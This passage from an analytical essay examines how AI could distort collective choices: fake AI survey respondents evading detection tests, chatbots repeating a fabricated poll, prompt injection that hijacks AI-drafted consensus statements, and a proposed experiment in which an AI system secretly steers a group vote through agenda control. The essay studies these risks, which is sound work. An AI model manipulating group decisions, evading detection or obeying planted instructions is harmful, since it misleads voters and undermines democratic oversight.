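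That figure depends as much on how close the election was as on AI. The polls averaged about 1,600 people, so the leads were about half a point to three points. Reversing a 65 to 35 split among 1,000 people, like Annenberg's majority on AI regulation, would take more than 300 fake answers. Small numbers of fake answers are most dangerous when opinion is evenly divided, or when a campaign studies a small subgroup such as cross-pressured voters.

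The number of fake answers already in surveys is disputed. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, gave the same detection tests to people in person and to respondents on seven online platforms. The failure rate was 2.4 per cent in person, compared with 6 per cent on the best platform and 41 per cent on the worst, Amazon's Mechanical Turk.

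A study described in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* found signs of AI in fewer than 1 per cent of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and in about 16 per cent of responses from Mechanical Turk. The survey company Prolific paid for the study and supplied the detection tool. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) also argue that Westwood's warnings are overstated. Their team includes one Prolific employee and Sunshine Hillygus, co-author of *The Persuadable Voter*. These results suggest that the share of AI responses depends heavily on the platform, and that most responses to well-run surveys still come from people.

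Zhang and colleagues find it reassuring that evading their tests is expensive. The only agent that always escaped detection cost $6.23 per survey, while the survey paid $1. This should deter people who fake answers for money, but not someone trying to mislead the public. At that price, 52 answers would cost about $324, although the buyer would also need accounts that the survey company selected.

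A polling firm caused similar trouble without fake respondents. On 20 October 2026, Wedgewood Polls admitted that it had been fabricating data. Innovating for the Public Good (2026), in *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS*, had been recording how seven AI and search services answered voters' questions about 63 close races. It found Wedgewood's figures in 869 of 151,872 answers, covering 15 races. Copilot gave 298 of those answers, ChatGPT 258, Claude 147 and Gemini 13.

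The chatbots had mostly taken the numbers from websites that collect polls, so people had been fooled before the chatbots were. One of those websites, FiftyPlusOne, later exposed the fraud by examining the firm's raw data. A false poll can alter a result without changing anyone's preferences, because strategic voters choose partly by who they think can win. Innovating for the Public Good did not measure whether any voter acted on these figures, which appeared in fewer than one in 170 answers.

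### How worried should we be?

The main concern is scale. A popular model could leave the same sort of speaker out of summaries for hundreds of committees, faster than anyone could check the summaries, whereas a careless clerk distorts the work of only one committee. This could happen without anyone intending it, so looking for a culprit would not help.

Some people will also try it deliberately. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026) reports simulations in which coordinated AI participants steered a population's beliefs. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) examines how instructions planted in a participant's text could hijack a consensus statement drafted by an AI system. The simulations concern persuasion, but the planted instructions would be heresthetic because they could change the group's statement without changing any member's mind.

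There are also reasons to doubt that AI systems can manipulate how collective choices are structured. If R has an AI adviser, L can get one too and look for a reply. This protects election campaigns better than it protects a consultation in which one system writes the only summary. Voters' resistance to persuasion is less reassuring, because heresthetic does not depend on persuading them. Their ability to vote strategically offers more protection, as it did in Pliny's Senate.

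Institutions that fix the agenda are probably the strongest protection against this kind of manipulation. An AI system can draft a killer amendment in seconds, but in the House of Representatives the amendment still needs a member to propose it and a special rule that allows a vote. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) gives a similar reason for keeping elections. Votes count equally and in a way people can understand, whereas people can't easily tell how much weight a model gave their comments.

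AI can also make manipulation easier to spot. Someone reading TechNet's poll could ask a chatbot which options were missing, and it might suggest a federal minimum that states could add to. Some AI interventions also don't push people towards a conclusion. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites an experiment by Argyle and colleagues in which AI suggestions for rephrasing messages made partisan discussions more respectful without shifting views on policy.

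The danger of manipulation seems greatest when one system summarises the submissions, drafts the options and ranks them on behalf of users who are not present. A legislature or an election divides those powers among people with opposing interests.

### What would a direct test look like?

A direct test would let an AI system change the structure of a choice but not argue about it or recommend an option. Members of small groups would first rank several options in private. The system would see their rankings and receive a secret target option, chosen at random. It could then decide which options came to a vote and in what order. After the vote, everyone would rank the options again.

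If the target won more often than under a random agenda, and people's rankings had not changed, the system would have manipulated the structure of the choice. In the three-voter cycle, any given target wins a third of the time under a random order if people vote sincerely, while a chair who knows the rankings can make it win every time. In real groups, the target's win rate would probably be somewhere between the two. Researchers could add a human chair for comparison, and a second AI system that warned the group about the agenda.

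Several recent studies contain parts of this design, though with AI systems in place of human voters:

- In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (2026), an AI agenda setter makes a single final offer to three AI representatives, who vote under majority rule or unanimity. The researchers record whether the result leaves any constituency worse off than no agreement would.
- *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (2026) calculates the best possible ballot in each election and compares it with the one the model casts. The same method could show how often an agenda setter's target could have won at all.
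- In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026), one of five AI committee members has a hidden link to the weakest of four candidates, which gives it a motive to manipulate.
- *Can AI agents make law?* (2026) had a model draft a constitution twice for each of 40 sessions, with the same instructions but different inputs. Reversing this, with the same inputs and different instructions, would show how much a drafter can change.

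Testing for unintended manipulation would be easier. Researchers could shuffle the order of the speeches in a debate, have one model summarise each version, and ask different groups to vote on the proposals after reading different summaries. If the winning proposal depended on who had spoken in the middle, the summaries would have changed the decision without anyone planning it.
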